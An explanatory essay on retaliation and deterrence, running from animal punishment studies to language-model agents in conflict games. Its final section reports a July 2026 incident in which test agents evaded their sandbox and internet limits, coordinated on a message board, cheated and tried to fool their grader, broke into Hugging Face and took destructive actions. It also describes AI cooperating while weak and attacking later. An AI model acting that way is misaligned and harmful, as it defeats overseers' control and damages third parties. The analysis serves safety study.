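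The presence of females also matters in *Anastatus disparis*, another wasp whose males sometimes kill each other. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis*, found that males fought harder when females were present and when there were more rivals, while relatedness made no difference. The effect of rivals is harder to explain, since *Phylogeography of lethal male fighting in a social spider mite* lists rare encounters with competitors among the conditions thought to favour lethal fighting, probably because killing one rival achieves little when many others remain.

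In 1993 Jürgen Heinze and Bert Hölldobler described wingless *Cardiocondyla* ant males that fight to the death over the young queens in their nest. Most male ants have a fixed supply of sperm, but these males keep producing it throughout their adult lives, so the survivor can go on mating as new queens emerge. Each male therefore risks a valuable future by fighting, but he can have that future only if he gets rid of his rivals. A rival that retreats without leaving the nest gains little by surviving. This is closer to Grafen's argument about animals shut out of breeding than to the idea that animals kill because they have a short future.

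### Who punishes whom

When one side is much stronger than the other, it can kill or punish with little risk to itself. In their 1995 review, Clutton-Brock and Parker wrote that punishment can make subordinates give up behaviour that would harm dominant animals. Raihani, Thornton and Bshary (2012), in *Punishment and cooperation in nature*, concluded that punishment is most likely where the two sides differ in strength or in the actions available to them.

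According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, punishers are mostly dominant animals, which also gain most when others cooperate because they eat and breed first. For example, Chancellor and Isbell (2008) describe dominant male red junglefowl that periodically challenge others that signal a similarly high status. Male cleaner fish chase females that cheat, but the females do not punish cheating males.

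There are exceptions. Chancellor and Isbell mention that female red-backed salamanders threaten and bite partners that mate with other females. Raihani and Bshary report that male vervet monkeys punish females that start fights with other groups, and that females punish males that fail to join in, even though the males are larger.

The earlier illustrative figures for punishing a thief show why stronger individuals usually punish weaker ones. Suppose punishment works half the time, each theft it prevents is worth 1, and the offender always fights back. The punisher loses 4 if it is beaten and nothing if it wins.

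| Punisher's chance of winning | Average loss from punishing | Later meetings needed to make up the loss | Value of w this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.86 |

If two equally strong animals can expect to meet five more times, either would gain by punishing the other, so both have a reason to behave. But if one of them would win three fights out of four, only that one would gain by punishing, so the weaker animal still has to behave while the stronger one can steal without being punished.

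Rough parity is therefore necessary for mutual restraint, but not for punishment. If dominants control subordinates by punishing them, a group may have plenty of punishment and little protection for the weak. Observers cannot infer from order in such a group that anything restrains its strongest members.

Unequal resources may also undermine restraint among animals. Raihani and Bshary describe a model in which individuals respect each other's resources as long as owners retaliate against raids. Once the gap between owners and the rest passes a critical level, raiding becomes the norm until the gap narrows.

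Punishment runs in the same direction among human volunteers when experimenters assign their strength. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, strong players punished more than weak ones and preferred weak targets, while weak players were less willing to punish strong partners. However, in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) found that players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment did not increase that likelihood, and in some conditions it made further defection and retaliation more likely.

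### How common punishment is

Biologists disagree about whether punishment is important in animal societies. Clutton-Brock and Parker thought it was common, but by 2019 Raihani and Bshary could point to only a few species in which researchers had documented it.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An animal that drives a competitor away from food gains the food at once, whether or not the competitor behaves differently next time. Some researchers call such attacks harassment because they have not seen lasting changes in the victim's behaviour. Raihani, Thornton and Bshary suggested that aggression with an immediate benefit often deters cheats well enough, which could explain why punishment in the strict sense is so rare.

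Riehl and Frederickson (2016), in *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, questioned whether there is much cheating to punish. They counted an animal as a cheat only if it had more offspring than cooperators and reduced its partners' success. Few reported cases met this standard, and uncooperative animals usually had fewer offspring than cooperative ones. On this view, many animals cooperate because it benefits them directly, and they would do so even without punishment.

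The question is hard to settle by watching undisturbed groups because, as Cant pointed out, animals rarely have to carry out an effective threat. Experimenters have therefore prevented some animals from doing their share and recorded how the others reacted.

In cooperatively breeding cichlids, such experiments support punishment. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, interfered separately with two kinds of help and found that the breeders' response depended on which kind was missing. Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky (2023), in *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders*, also concluded that coercion makes subordinates help more. García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024), in *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*, found that helpers had to help in order to stay in the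 territory, but that breeders accepted less help from relatives. All three studies come from Michael Taborsky's research group, so they provide little evidence of how widespread such coercion is.

By contrast, *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that female house mice, which often nurse their young together, did not punish a "lazy" partner, even after she had been absent for 12 hours. A mother that attacks a partner of similar rank risks an even fight, while a breeding cichlid risks much less because it is dominant over its helpers. The mouse study suggests that punishment may evolve more easily under a strict hierarchy, and that animals of similar rank may instead adjust their own effort in response to their partner's. However, the mice spent no more time nursing while their partner was away.

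## Experiments with AI agents in conflict games

Unlike field biologists studying chimpanzee communities, researchers who run games between AI agents can control how often two sides meet and how strong each side is. They can also run the same game hundreds of times. The agents in the experiments below are all language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The researchers write a prompt, a text that explains the rules and payoffs, and treat the model's answer as its move.

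### Repeated encounters

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, so the continuation probability w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values of w are above the thresholds given earlier for cooperating with the unforgiving Grim (one half) and with tit for tat (two thirds), and the third is below both.

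Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of twelve types. Ten types were simple programs, including Grim, tit for tat and one that moved at random. The other two were language models from OpenAI and Google. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and types with above-average scores received more copies for the next phase. Before each move, a language model received the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the recent moves in that match. It then wrote a short explanation and chose its move.

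The table compares the average total from cooperating with Grim and from always defecting against it, ignoring a cap of 30 rounds. The last two columns show how often the newer pair of models cooperated with all their opponents.

| Chance of ending | Cooperating with Grim | Always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) cooperated | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
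| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the theory and almost stopped cooperating when another round became unlikely. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. The two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, played only in the 10% and 25% settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated about 80% of the time in both, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%.

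In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. The other 8 players left at the end followed a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. It had retaliated on five of the six occasions when an opponent exploited it and the match continued, which suggests that its play was not the "pure, unconditional cooperation" Payne and Alloui-Cros describe. Most matches ended before it could retaliate. Ordinary tit for tat died out in the same phase, so willingness to retaliate did not save either of them.

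The models differed more in how readily they forgave. Just after an opponent had exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16% of the time in the 10% tournament and 19% in the 25% tournament, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3% and 2% of the time. Both were more forgiving in the seventh tournament, which also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. That tournament had a 10% chance of ending each match and began with four copies each of the three models, a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy.

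These forgiveness rates allow a rough estimate of how well each model's retaliation would deter an opponent. The estimate assumes that the model cooperates at first and then follows its average rates, while its opponent defects in every round. An opponent that cooperated throughout would earn 30 in an average match.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after both defect | Constant defector's total |
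|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 33 |

By this estimate, Claude's retaliation was too weak to make cooperation worthwhile, even with w at 0.9. But the rates are averages over all opponents, and Claude might have stopped forgiving one that defected every time. Despite its forgiveness, Claude finished with 5 of the 20 places in the tournament, where all three models cooperated more than 90% of the time. Gemini finished with 6 and GPT-4o mini with 3.

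Gemini made one of its few cooperative moves in the 75% tournament because it got the expected length of the match wrong. Its explanation gave four rounds, which would be right for a 25% chance of ending, instead of 1.33, and argued that such a long future justified cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the written reasoning affects the choice. If so, an agent's restraint depends on its estimate of w, which may be wrong even when the prompt includes the information needed to calculate it.

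The researchers ran each combination of models and ending probability only once, apart from a repeat of the 10% setting in which they kept reintroducing a random player. The final numbers of copies could therefore have been different by chance. The drop in Gemini's cooperation is more reliable, since Gemini made nearly 1,400 decisions in the 75% tournament. But the models were small, cheap and now old, so the results don't show how either company's current models would play.

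### Games that end with the first attack

In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a victim cannot retaliate because the game ends after any period with an attack. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection, so an agent does worst when it does nothing and is attacked. The prompt gave only this ranking, without numerical payoffs.

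A Dove and a Retaliator would do equally badly in this game, because neither attacks first and neither can move again after an attack. An attacker faces no reprisal and gives up only the peaceful periods that might have followed. But an agent that expects an attack can avoid the worst outcome by attacking in the same period. The game tests pre-emption, like the earlier model of first strikes if the opening attack always worked.

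Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that an agent adds them up over the periods. Let a be the chance that the other agent attacks now, and assume that if neither attacks now, both keep the peace from then on. Attacking earns 5 − 4a on average, while holding back earns 3(1 − a)/(1 − w). When w is 0.5, holding back is better as long as a is below 0.5. When w is 0.9, holding back is better unless the other agent is almost certain to attack (a above about 0.96).

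Chupilkin tested four models in four versions of the game, running 20 games per model in each version, or 320 in all. In every game, copies of the same model played each other. The basic version had two agents that did not know how long the game would last. Of the other three, one added a third agent, one told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, and one let the two agents send messages. The table shows the share of games with an attack. The figures for individual models are derived from the published totals and differences.

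| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini (Google) | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The average for the basic version was 65%, but individual models ranged from 0% to 95%, so a different choice of models could have given almost any average. Of the 52 basic games with an attack, 51 ended in the first period, before either agent had learned anything about the other.

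The disagreement may be partly due to different interpretations of the game, because the prompt did not specify whether payoffs add up from one period to the next. If the ranking describes the whole game, an agent does better by attacking, no matter what the other agent does. GPT-5's explanation was consistent with this interpretation and included the claim that an attack would guarantee avoiding the worst payoff. Sonnet's explanation described peace as a source of continuing good outcomes that an attack would end.

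Sonnet's peaceful record is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because Sonnet played only against copies of itself. A population of Doves is also peaceful until a Hawk enters it. Testing whether Sonnet's restraint would survive would require matching it against models that attack, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did with older models in their mixed tournaments.

#### A third agent

With three agents, the share of games with an attack rose from 65% to 81.3%. The share should rise somewhat even if no agent became more aggressive, because one attacker is enough to end the game. If the agents in a game choose independently and each model's readiness to attack stays the same, adding a third agent raises the share to about 71%.

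The agents also became more aggressive. In the last period of each game, 49% of agents attacked in the basic version and 62% in the three-agent version.

Most of the increase beyond 71% came from Sonnet, which had never attacked when it faced only one opponent but attacked in 6 of its 20 games with three agents. Chupilkin found that with more agents present, the models wrote more often about the danger that someone would attack first.

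#### A known end

Every game ended in an attack when the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods. All four versions had this limit, so only the agents' knowledge of it had changed. The result fits the earlier argument about a known last meeting.

Several models wrote out this argument before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. In the other 20, the agents stayed peaceful for a while even though they knew when the game would end. The change was largest for Sonnet, which went from no attacks to an attack in every game. A model that seems peaceful by disposition may therefore be holding back because it does not know when the game will end.

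#### Messages

Fewer games had an attack when agents could send messages (42.5%) than when they could not. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity, but nearly all the difference came in the first period, when 33 games had an attack with messaging and 51 without. According to the description of the game, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so no agent could yet have read a reassuring one.

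The agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk later, or because the new instructions made cooperation seem more appropriate. Messages might still have helped keep the peace after the first period, but they had little room to improve on the basic version, where peace that survived the first period nearly always lasted.

Some messages addressed the danger of a first strike. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. If both agents followed the rule, neither would need to attack out of fear of a surprise. But nothing enforced the rule, and an agent that broke it would end the game before the other could respond.

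### Robbery, resistance and submission

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world in which agents could fight back during a robbery, while the food or land was still at stake. The nine agents, all run by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, trade, give something away or try to rob another agent, who could resist or concede.

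An agent that conceded to a robber became the robber's subordinate and could never again refuse its demands. In return, the robber was supposed to protect it from others. If the robber later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates came under that agent too. The researchers compared this with the theory of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that people would escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

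In the standard runs, all the other agents eventually submitted to one agent. The table shows how behaviour changed at that point, averaged over 85 runs, some with variations on the standard settings.

| Share of all actions | Before everyone had submitted | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery attempts that met resistance | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
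| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

In the one run that Dai and colleagues plotted day by day, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at first, and all the agents had submitted by day 21.

Before then, victims fought back in about four out of five robberies, yet robbery remained frequent. One reason may be that a failed robbery did the robber little harm. In an example from an agent's memory, a robber that lost a fight gained nothing and dropped one unit in social position. Retaliation is also a weak deterrent in the hawk-dove game when C, the cost of injury, is low.

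#### Built-in parity

The researchers kept the agents' strengths close together so that no one agent would dominate too early. They drew each agent's strength from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent that is stronger than its opponent by d has a 1/(1 + e^(−d)) chance of winning a fight.

Under this rule, the strongest of nine agents would typically be about 0.6 stronger than the weakest and would beat it only 64% of the time. When V = 2 and C = 4, the threshold for attacking a Retaliator is winning five fights in six, which would require a strength advantage of about 1.6, or eight standard deviations. The standard runs therefore show what happens when agents are roughly equal in strength, but can't show whether restraint depends on that equality.

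One agent still came to dominate. Even a fight between near equals has a loser, and under the rules, an agent that conceded once had to submit for life. An agent could therefore gain control of the whole group without being much stronger than any other member. As in animal groups that dominants control by punishment, the peace that followed was one-sided, because subordinates could not refuse the sovereign's robberies.

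#### Effects of the prompt

The instructions account for much of this behaviour. They described the agents as self-centred and free of ethical restraint, and told them that robbery could raise their status but farming could not. They also discouraged a victim from conceding to a robber that had never beaten it. Once an agent had submitted, the instructions barred it from acting against its superior, so some of the fall in robbery came directly from the rules.

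Hunger is a less likely cause. A farming agent's harvest was its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land yielded 5 units of food on average, five times what the agent ate in a day. At the start, at least, the agents could easily have fed themselves without robbing anyone, although Dai and colleagues describe this as a world of scarcity.

When the researchers restricted the model to its most probable answers, robbery and resistance were the only actions left. This suggests that violence was the model's standard response to the prompt. The number meant to set each agent's aggressiveness had no clear effect.

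#### Learning from resistance

Robbers waited longer before their next robbery if their victim had resisted than if it had conceded. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that retaliation changes an attacker's later behaviour. But a robber whose victim concedes also gains a subordinate that it can rob again without a fight, which may explain the shorter wait after a concession. If so, resistance did not deter the robber.

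Memory also affected how soon victims submitted. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When Dai and colleagues cut this to a single day, it took more than 90 days on average for everyone to submit to one agent. Agents with longer memories recalled their defeats and gave in sooner. Memory helps victims punish attackers in the repeated games described earlier, but here it mostly led them to submit.

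### Training an opponent to give way

The models in the experiments described so far did not change as a result of playing. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make moves that earned more points more likely. It tested whether one agent could take advantage of the way another learns.

One of their games was repeated Chicken, another name for the hawk-dove game. Each player either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if both go straight, each gets −5. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 14, so fights are much more harmful than in the standing example.

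The researchers first trained two ordinary learners against each other, adjusting both after every 20 rounds. In each of ten runs, one player learned to swerve and the other to go straight, but which player gave way varied from run to run. Over the ten runs, each player averaged 2.00 per round, which could be mistaken for peaceful sharing.

The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper" that saw a running count of past outcomes. They adjusted the shaper only after its opponent had completed five rounds of learning, so its training rewarded moves for their effect on what the opponent learned as well as for the points they earned immediately. The shaper soon almost stopped swerving, and the opponent learned to give way. Over five runs, the shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. The results were nearly the same against opponents that began by swerving about 75%, 50% or 25% of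 the time.

This resembles the contest of endurance in the repeated hawk-dove game. Against a player that always goes straight, swerving earns 1 and going straight earns −5, so an opponent that learns from its points will learn to stop fighting back. A Retaliator is committed to fighting back by its inherited rule. Ordinary learning removes that commitment, and so removes the threat that might have deterred the shaper.

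The shaper also succeeded in a game where its opponent would have gained by fighting back. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 4, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent averaged 0.10, although the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper first kept its opponent cooperating by cooperating some of the time, then gradually cooperated less.

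The same method produced cooperation when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it did best if both players cooperated. The shaper then averaged 5.88 out of a possible 6, and its opponent averaged 2.86 out of the 3 available from mutual cooperation, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other.

The researchers tested the shaper only against ordinary learners, not against a fixed Retaliator or another shaper, so it is unclear whether the shaper would back down from those opponents, as a Bully does, or keep going straight. They also used only one small model, gemma-2-2b-it, which answered with a single letter and could not send messages or leave the game.

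### Wording, familiar games and painless losses

Small changes in wording can alter how aggressively a model plays. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the letters that stood for the two moves to create opponents with different starting habits. This lowered the initial chance of swerving from roughly 75% to 25%, although the game was the same. Training largely overcame the difference, and the shaper also succeeded when the researchers reworded the prompt. But models that play without such training have nothing to correct an accidental effect of the wording.

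Chupilkin did not test other wordings, arguing that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from and that a reworded prompt may describe a different game. This is reasonable, but how much of the 65% depends on the particular prompt remains unknown. The comparisons between versions of the game are more reliable, because adding a third agent or a known end raised the number of attacks for every model that was not already attacking in all its games.

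The models were also trained on text about many of these games. In the tournaments, Gemini's explanations mentioned tit for tat and described its success. In the games with a known end, the models' output repeated the textbook proof that cooperation should collapse. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were not just repeating their training text, since models presumably trained on the same literature played very differently. This shows that the literature doesn't determine a single way of playing, but not that a model would apply the same reasoning to a real dispute over computing time or money, where nobody has labelled the choices or listed the payoffs.

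Losses in these games also differ from an animal's injuries. Natural selection has favored animals that avoid serious wounds, but when a language model scores 0 instead of 3, only a number in its next prompt changes. In the evolutionary tournaments, low scores reduced the number of copies of a model but didn't change how the remaining copies played. Only the reinforcement-learning experiment changed a model in response to its losses, and that model learned to give way.

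None of the games included an attack that sometimes leaves the victim less able to fight. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a player that has just lost a round can still make either move in the next. In the survival world, each agent's strength stayed the same, and in Chupilkin's game any attack ended play for everyone. The experiments therefore don't show how agents behave when a first strike might disable its victim. They also don't test hidden attackers, because any victim that could respond knew which agent had attacked it.

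## Deployed AI agents and the conditions for deterrence

In most of the games between language models, the rules set who was playing, how strong each side was and what counted as a loss. Outside such games, retaliation restrains an attacker only if the victim can find the attacker, is likely to meet it again and can make it lose something that matters to it. The attacker must also not be too strong or too quick for the victim to resist. An attack in July 2026 left a detailed record on most of these conditions, although it is a single incident from one company's tests.

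OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many got round both limits, set up a shared message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. No customer was using these agents, but the systems they attacked were real.

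### Finding the attacker

One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and history. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call each agent an instance in *IDs for AI Systems*. A victim might trace an attack to the instance, the model, the company that runs the model or the user who assigned the task, and retaliating against one may not affect the others.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had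 used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents.

Attribution therefore took nine days, even though the attackers' developer was investigating a related break-in on its own systems. By then most of the attackers no longer existed. METR identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped running by early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

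In the repeated hawk-dove game, deterrence weakens sharply when retaliation is delayed. Suppose two players meet once a day and would otherwise share, and that an attacker takes everything until its victim identifies it, then yields in every later meeting. If retaliation starts after n meetings, sharing is at least as good for the attacker as attacking only when wⁿ is at least one half, where w is the chance of another meeting. For n = 1, the threshold for w is one half, as before. For a delay of nine days, w must be at least 0.93, so the attacker must expect at least 12 more meetings. If identifying the attacker took twelve weeks, w would have to be at least 0.992, and the attacker would have to expect about 120 more meetings.

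A defender can also detect a single suspicious act without recognising an attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

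The agents also had trouble identifying one another. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. But afterwards, METR could trace almost any message to the agent that had written it, because it had nearly complete records. Those records belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face could not have done the same.

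### Cheap names

An attacker that can change its name can escape a bad reputation even if the victim sees exactly what it did. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on the internet. In their model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can look up the past behaviour attached to any name. After each round, a fixed share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

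If names are permanent, one round of punishment is enough to deter cheating. A player that cheats gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. Its next partner then defects, and the cheater must cooperate anyway to restore its reputation, so it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average as long as the chance of another round, 1 − α, is at least one half.

If new names are free, the cheat can meet each partner as a newcomer under a new name and earn 2 in every round. Cooperation can survive if established players defect against all newcomers and trust them only after they have accepted this for a while. The cheat then gains nothing by changing its name, but honest newcomers face the same treatment. Friedman and Resnick proved that, once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium allows substantially more cooperation than this.

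This solution suits AI agents poorly. A newcomer accepts bad treatment because it expects to recover the loss later, but an agent that exists for a single task has no chance to recover it. Friedman and Resnick also considered charging an entry fee for each name. In their game, a fee of 2 would deter cheats as well as one round of bad treatment does, but it would keep out honest players who expect to gain little. Finally, they proposed giving each person one permanent name per community without revealing the person's identity.

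That requires someone to check that nobody gets two names. Such checks can rely on people's bodies or social ties. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that neither works for an AI agent, which its operator can duplicate at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct.

A good reputation may even encourage theft. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings it more business, and with it control over more of other people's money. At any point it can take part of that money, abandon its name and start again.

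Suppose an agent earns 1 per task and has a 95% chance of getting another task after each one. A client entrusts it with 10. If it steals the money and then earns nothing for five tasks while it builds a new reputation, it loses only 4.3 in expected earnings, so theft pays. If rebuilding takes twenty tasks, it loses 12.2 and does better to stay honest. But if its good record attracts a client who entrusts it with 15, theft pays again. Gatta and colleagues add a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A deposit of 6 would be enough to deter the theft of 10 when rebuilding takes five tasks, although deposits also make honest work more expensive.

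Reputations can be easy to acquire, as the live registry ERC-8004 shows. It lets anyone register an AI agent on a public blockchain and other users rate that agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected its records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
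| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but this does little if one person can operate many accounts. Faking a good reputation costs little, and a rival can also make an honest agent look like a cheat for a few cents. This second problem matters as much as the first, because a threat works only if offenders suffer more than the innocent. The registry was only a few months old and most of its entries were placeholders, so these figures describe an early experiment.

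### Tying agents to people

Most proposals for identifying agents try to link them to someone accountable for them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested giving each agent instance an identifier tied to information such as its past incidents and the company running it. If an instance creates others, the new identifiers could point back to it, so an investigator could trace a harmful campaign to its source. The system would have to prevent attackers from forging identifiers or attaching someone else's to their own agents.

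*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares binding an agent to a person or company with registering a car. The number plate lets the authorities, but not other drivers, identify the owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to fake reviews. If a hundred favourable reviews all come from agents with the same owner, a reputation system could disregard them.

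These schemes are not yet common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most of the widely used agents it examined do not by default disclose that they are AI to the people they deal with. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Such schemes would also have been of limited use to Hugging Face, because agents that break out of a closed test don't present identifiers to their victims.

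### Meeting again

An instance of an AI agent may exist for a few minutes or a few days, and its chance of meeting a particular victim again, w, is often close to zero, but the model behind it may meet the same victim thousands of times. The relevant value of w depends on whether anything carries over from one instance to the next.

In the July attack, knowledge that helped with attacks outlasted the agents that had gathered it. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Other agents posted their findings as their runs were ending. The record contains no example of a later agent trying to avoid a penalty that an earlier agent had suffered.

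Agents near the end of their runs were treated differently by others, and may also have behaved differently. Members of the group looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try risky experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. They told agents that had already seen a stolen answer that those agents would fail anyway and had nothing to lose. Grafen's desperado effect rests on the same reasoning, that an individual with no prospects risks little by fighting. But his animals would fight for their own benefit, while these agents took risks to get information for others.

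### What an agent can lose

In the evolutionary models, an injury matters because it reduces the number of offspring an animal leaves. An AI agent has no offspring in this sense, and nothing guarantees that a loss will affect its choices. The closest equivalent to an injury in the July tests was failing the task. One agent promised to run a risky experiment but delayed, and in its written reasoning it said it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget. It seems to have gone ahead in the end. Written reasoning may not reveal what drives a model, but this agent's behaviour was consistent with treating failure as a loss.

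Hugging Face could not impose that loss. Shutting the agents out ended whatever they were gaining from the attack but did not leave them worse off than if they had never attacked. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one planned to wait until the service recovered.

The agents also misjudged what they stood to gain. According to OpenAI, most of them had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They kept going because they expected the marking program to check how they had found the answers, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would help them fool it. The program made no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores. A larger penalty would deter an agent like this only if the agent included it in its calculation, which already misjudged the gain.

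The consequences fell instead on people and companies. Hugging Face had to repair its systems. OpenAI locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model involved, paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work. It also brought in outside investigators.

A company satisfies several of the conditions for deterrence much better than its agents do. It has a fixed name, deals with the same partners for years and has much to lose. Retaliation against the company can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't affect the agents directly, as long as the company can control them. OpenAI's later tests suggest that it could often have controlled its agents. Under the instructions and controls of its public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to break into other systems in the same kind of test could fall by a factor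 of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

This deterrence acts on the developer, so it fails if the developer can't supervise the agents or if nobody knows who the developer is. The victim also has to rely on someone else to correct the offender, whereas in cleaner fish the male that loses his food chases the female that cheated.

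### Would rival agents check each other?

In the earlier examples, an attacker benefited from attacking a Retaliator only if it would win more than five fights in six, or could disable its victim with the first blow more than two thirds of the time. People who expect AI agents to restrain each other are in effect assuming that no agent will gain such an advantage over all the others.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to consist largely of many specialised systems, and argued that people could use some of them to check the work of others. He also argued that systems with different knowledge, roles and circumstances would struggle to conspire, especially if people controlled their communication.

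Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described how the check could disappear if one project moved far enough ahead. Its AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world before anyone caught up. He also warned that an AI might cooperate while it was weak and attack only once it could win, so others could not judge the danger from its earlier good behaviour. In hawk-dove terms, a lead makes an AI more likely to win a fight, and surprise makes its first blow more likely to be decisive.

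The July attack was very unequal, as hundreds of agents targeted one company's systems at once. According to Willison's timeline, they went from a first foothold to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Their speed helped them get in, but the initial attack did not disable Hugging Face, which could still detect, stop and report it.

The record of similar agents checking each other is mostly discouraging. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined. A few refused because they judged the attack wrong or outside their task. OpenAI found that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In another case, an agent hesitated over an unauthorised step but went ahead after a different agent posted its approval, so contact with other agents could also weaken restraint.

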